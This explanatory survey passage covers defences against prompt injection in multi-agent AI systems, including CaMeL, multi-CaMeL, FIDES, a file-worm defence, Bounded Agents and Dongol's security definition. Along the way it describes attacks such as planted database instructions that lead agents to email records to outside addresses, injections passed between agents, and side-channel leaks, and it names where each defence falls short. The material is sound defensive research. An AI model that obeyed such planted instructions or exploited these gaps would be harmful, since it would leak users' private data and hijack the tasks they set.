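In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail between agents even when every agent uses it. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One sub-agent fetched the applicants' records from a database, and another sent notifications. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address.

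The orchestrator and the database agent followed their original plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treats such a message as its user's request. That planner read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

The same could happen in the running example. If agent B's program reads the summary from the memory store as data, the planted line never reaches its planner. If agent A instead sends B a message consisting of "send this to the supervisor" and the summary, the line becomes part of B's instructions.

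Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any hierarchy where agents call one another as tools and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can pass any tool's result to any other tool, and it does not show how common the failure is.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Agent B's planner would receive only a request to send the attached content to the supervisor.

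To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attacked cases per model in each setting. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
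| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The 0.2% amounts to about nine successes in 4,745 runs, and all nine crossed from one agent to another in the way just described. This low rate is not evidence that such crossings are rare, because AgentDojo's attacks predate this design and an attacker who knew about the weakness could target it. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so these attacks can't show whether CaMeL helps that model. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results concern only the agents' plans.

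The loss in usefulness was larger. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format before either version worked reasonably well.

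### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent plan one step at a time. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. One, a taint label, marks data from an untrusted source and everything derived from it. The other lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter labels. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

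Software checks the labels against two rules before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if it chose that action without untrusted text in its context, and information may go only to people allowed to read it.

In the running example, applying the first rule to an ordinary agent would stop it from emailing anyone, including the supervisor, once the page entered its context. FIDES avoids this by putting the page in a variable. The planner receives the variable's name, has a quarantined model summarise the contents into a second variable, and emails the summary to the supervisor. The decision to send and the address both come from the user's request, so the software allows the call even though the body of the email is untrusted. If the planner opened the variable and read the planted line, its context would become untrusted and the software would block both emails.

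Some tasks require the planner to learn something from outside data. If a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested by email, the planner has to know whether there was a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker can still make that answer false, but one bit can't carry an instruction, so an operator may decide to let the planner see the answer.

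Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table's second column gives the number of successful attacks after they checked the logs, and the other columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with the rules | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
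| FIDES, rules off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, rules on | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The rules provide the security, since 21 attacks succeeded without them. The variables recover some of the usefulness lost to the rules. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent bound by the same rules. Averaged over the four settings, however, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 84%.

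A better model narrows the gap. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, compared with 41% with a weaker model. Both models are old, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with stronger models, which suggests that FIDES would reduce task completion less with today's models.

Some losses will remain no matter how good the model is. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The file is much like the shared to-do list that He and colleagues exclude from their definition of injection. FIDES blocks the resulting payments because the file is untrusted, even though the user wanted the agent to follow its instructions.

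The zero in the last row also depends on what Costa and colleagues counted as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own program recorded three successes against FIDES with the rules on, but they reclassified all three. One of their grounds for reclassifying an attack was that the injection changed only the text an agent wrote, without changing its actions or leaking anything. As in the AttriGuard tests, this way of counting leaves out text that could carry an attack to its next reader.

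### Breaking the return path

Zha and Wang propose a defence against worms that survive in files. It targets the sequence they identified, in which an agent writes tainted content to a file, later reads it, and then takes a high-risk action, such as messaging other agents, running commands or changing files that the software loads automatically.

They distinguish two ways of reading a file. In an exposed read, the text reaches a model or something else that may act on it. In an opaque read, a local program inspects the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code. The main rule restricts exposed reads:

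tainted file + exposed read + high-risk tools available → deny

Three further controls cover cases that this rule would handle badly. The files that define an agent's identity and policies stay sealed while it runs. New memories go into a holding area that the software never loads automatically. They move to trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format, come from an approved source and have an expiry date. An agent that reads outside content loses its high-risk tools until the software resets its context or a check outside the model clears the content.

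Under Zha and Wang's theorem, no attacker-controlled content can then complete the sequence, however many agents or files it passes through. The proof has two cases. If the content comes back through a file, an agent must have written it there earlier, so the file is tainted and the software blocks the exposed read. If it comes directly from outside, the agent can read it but has no high-risk tools for passing it on.

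The theorem assumes that the software detects every exposed read and high-risk action. It also assumes that the labels are correct at the start, that they persist through restarts and file renames, and that the model can't remove them.

In the running example, agent A reads the page and loses its high-risk tools. It can still write the summary to an ordinary file, which the software marks as tainted. Agent B must give up its email tool before it can read that file. This stops the attack, but the supervisor doesn't receive the summary unless a separate check clears it or a person approves the email.

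The theorem's proof assumes that the software denies every high-risk action after an agent has read untrusted content. The design, however, also lets the software ask a person to approve the action, and that approval can complete the sequence that the theorem rules out.

Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. They tested it on one of their three frameworks and give no task-completion figures, so it is unknown how much the defence would hinder legitimate work in practice. The example suggests that it could considerably hinder agents whose main job is to read outside material and tell others about it.

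### Passing on less authority

Bounded Agents, Muruaga's design, assumes that an attacker will take over some agent and limits what that agent can reach. When one agent delegates to another, software outside both models calculates the delegate's permissions, damage ceiling and remaining budget, none of which can exceed the delegator's. An agent anywhere in the chain can therefore reach only what every agent above it could already reach.

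Muruaga gives illustrative damage scores of 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer record, 0.78 for external email and 0.88 for a production database. Suppose the first agent has permission for all five and a ceiling of 1. By default, each delegate's ceiling is 70% of its delegator's.

| Agent | Ceiling | Resources within reach |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | All five |
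| Second | 0.70 | Calendar, document |
| Third | 0.49 | Calendar, document |
| Fourth | 0.34 | Calendar |

If earlier agents had already used 0.14 of the budget, the third agent would have 0.49 − 0.14 = 0.35 left and could not access the document either.

If agent A delegated the emailing to agent B under these settings, B couldn't write to the attacker's outside address. It could still write to the supervisor if the operator listed internal email as a separate resource with a low score. But if the supervisor worked outside the organization, B would need external email, and the operator would have to raise B's ceiling. The theorem allows this as long as no agent's ceiling is higher than that of the agent that delegated to it. If every agent had the same ceiling and permissions, the last agent in the chain could do as much damage as the first.

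The limit also applies only down the chain of delegation. A sub-agent returns its results to the agent that delegated the work, which may have wider permissions. If a planted line in those results misleads the delegator, the possible damage depends on the delegator's permissions. The theorem does not limit how many agents an injection reaches.

Muruaga adds a check on combinations of actions. An agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send external email, but not both in one session. To keep the result from depending on whether a model resisted the attack, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs, after the agent's first legitimate call. Across all four settings, data and money left the system in 75 to 100% of cases without the checks and in none with them. Unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the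 attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the user's task, so the software couldn't distinguish them from legitimate actions.

The protection lowered the completion rate for users' tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval. The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. Removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of InjecAgent's data-theft attacks through, compared with none before.

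The software discards its record of past actions when a session ends, which is a more serious limitation against attacks that use persistent memory. An agent that reads a confidential file in one session and sends its contents out in another passes the check. Muruaga tested this case and lists it as a known limitation.

### What counts as an attack

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) defines security by comparing an agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same controls but never obeys outside text. An agent is secure if an injection doesn't let an attacker tell apart any secrets that the attacker couldn't also tell apart through the reference agent, perhaps by sending it a different input. The proof checker Isabelle verified the paper's definitions and proofs.

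Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker instead plants an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. The assistant is still secure against this attack under Dongol's definition, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. It would be insecure if the injection also got it to send a password-reset code, which no meeting request would have revealed.

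Whether the running example counts as an attack also depends on the definition. If the page is public and the summary contains nothing private, the outside recipient learns none of the user's secrets, so there is no leak by Dongol's definition. AgentDojo would still count the email as a successful attack if sending it were the attacker's goal, and Peters-Gill and colleagues would count it as a hijacked plan. Dongol explicitly excludes hijacking without a leak and systems of several agents. An agent could therefore meet Dongol's definition and still delete a user's files or pass a planted line to a colleague's assistant.

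Whether a design is secure also depends on what the attacker can observe. One of Dongol's 25 small test agents has a planner that never sees untrusted text, and CaMeL-style labels that stop private values from leaving. It is secure if the attacker sees only outgoing messages, but it can leak if the attacker also sees the contents of requests that the software refuses. In this example, the labels also block the legitimate reply.

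Another agent sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on what the quarantined model answers. Both numbers are harmless constants, so they pass the label check. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, the number sent reveals something about those notes. FIDES has the same kind of gap. Costa and colleagues prove that it restricts direct data flows, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. CaMeL has a stricter mode intended to close the gap, which Dongol leaves for future work.

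Dongol's most general positive result is for a "fence", which permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. This makes any plan secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of messages, provided each injection makes a single tool call and the times at which the model obeys don't depend on secrets or on the software's responses. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough, because an injected call can first send out private data already in the agent's memory.

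An agent that has to reply to the email it has just read can't work under such a restriction. Dongol points out that software that refuses every action would also satisfy the security definition, so a proof has to come with a separate test of whether the agent can still do its job.

### Labels, readers and approvals

Every design that uses labels needs someone to assign them correctly. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. The operator of a real system wouldn't have such a complete list of where attacks would come from. A calendar might look like a trusted source until an outsider sends an invitation, as in the Google Assistant demonstration. If the software labels that invitation as trusted, it can enforce every rule correctly and still let the attack through.

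Text can be correctly labelled and still be false. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The same attack could also produce a false summary, which the supervisor would receive in a properly authorised email. Their stricter option also requires the content of the email body to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send any summaries of untrusted pages.

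The planted line could also survive in the summary and reach the supervisor's assistant. Unless that assistant receives and enforces the labels, it treats the summary as an ordinary email from a colleague. CaMeL or FIDES would have prevented the theft inside the first system but let the injection pass to the next, which is how the attacks on email and shared documents spread.

When the rules block useful work, operators can have a person approve exceptions. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, where people stop reading what they approve. Approval requests can also lead operators to give up the protection, as when an OpenClaw operator downgraded the software because of them.

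Having a person approve an exact message is clearly better than having them approve the next use of a tool, though it gives them more to read. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves her assistant's next use of the email tool, and an injected call uses that approval first to send private data. If she approves the exact message instead, only that message can go out. An attacker who can measure timing may still learn something, because an injected call that happens to match the approved message sends it early, but for most users this leak is minor.

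### Use and official guidance

There is little evidence that commercial products use these designs. Microsoft researchers published a tutorial and code for FIDES, and Muruaga released a working implementation of Bounded Agents. The results for FIDES, multi-CaMeL, Bounded Agents and Zha and Wang's defence come from benchmarks or laboratory systems. Some products do enforce narrower limits outside the model, such as ChatGPT's restrictions on opening links from emails.

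Government agencies have begun to recommend containment in more general terms. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced it on April 30 and CISA (2026) on May 1.

The guidance advises organisations to anticipate what could go wrong, assess how it would affect their operations, and continuously monitor their agents. Until security practices and standards mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish). According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, the guidance also recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with lower-risk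 tasks. In July, ASD's ACSC (2026) repeated its warning about the dangers of agents, including prompt injection and failures that cascade across connected systems.

Under the guidance, organisations should also consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If the user in the running example wanted the same page summarised every week, a script could fetch it, call a model without tools to summarise it, and email the result to one fixed address. The script would work much like a CaMeL plan, except that a person would write it once, without a planning model.
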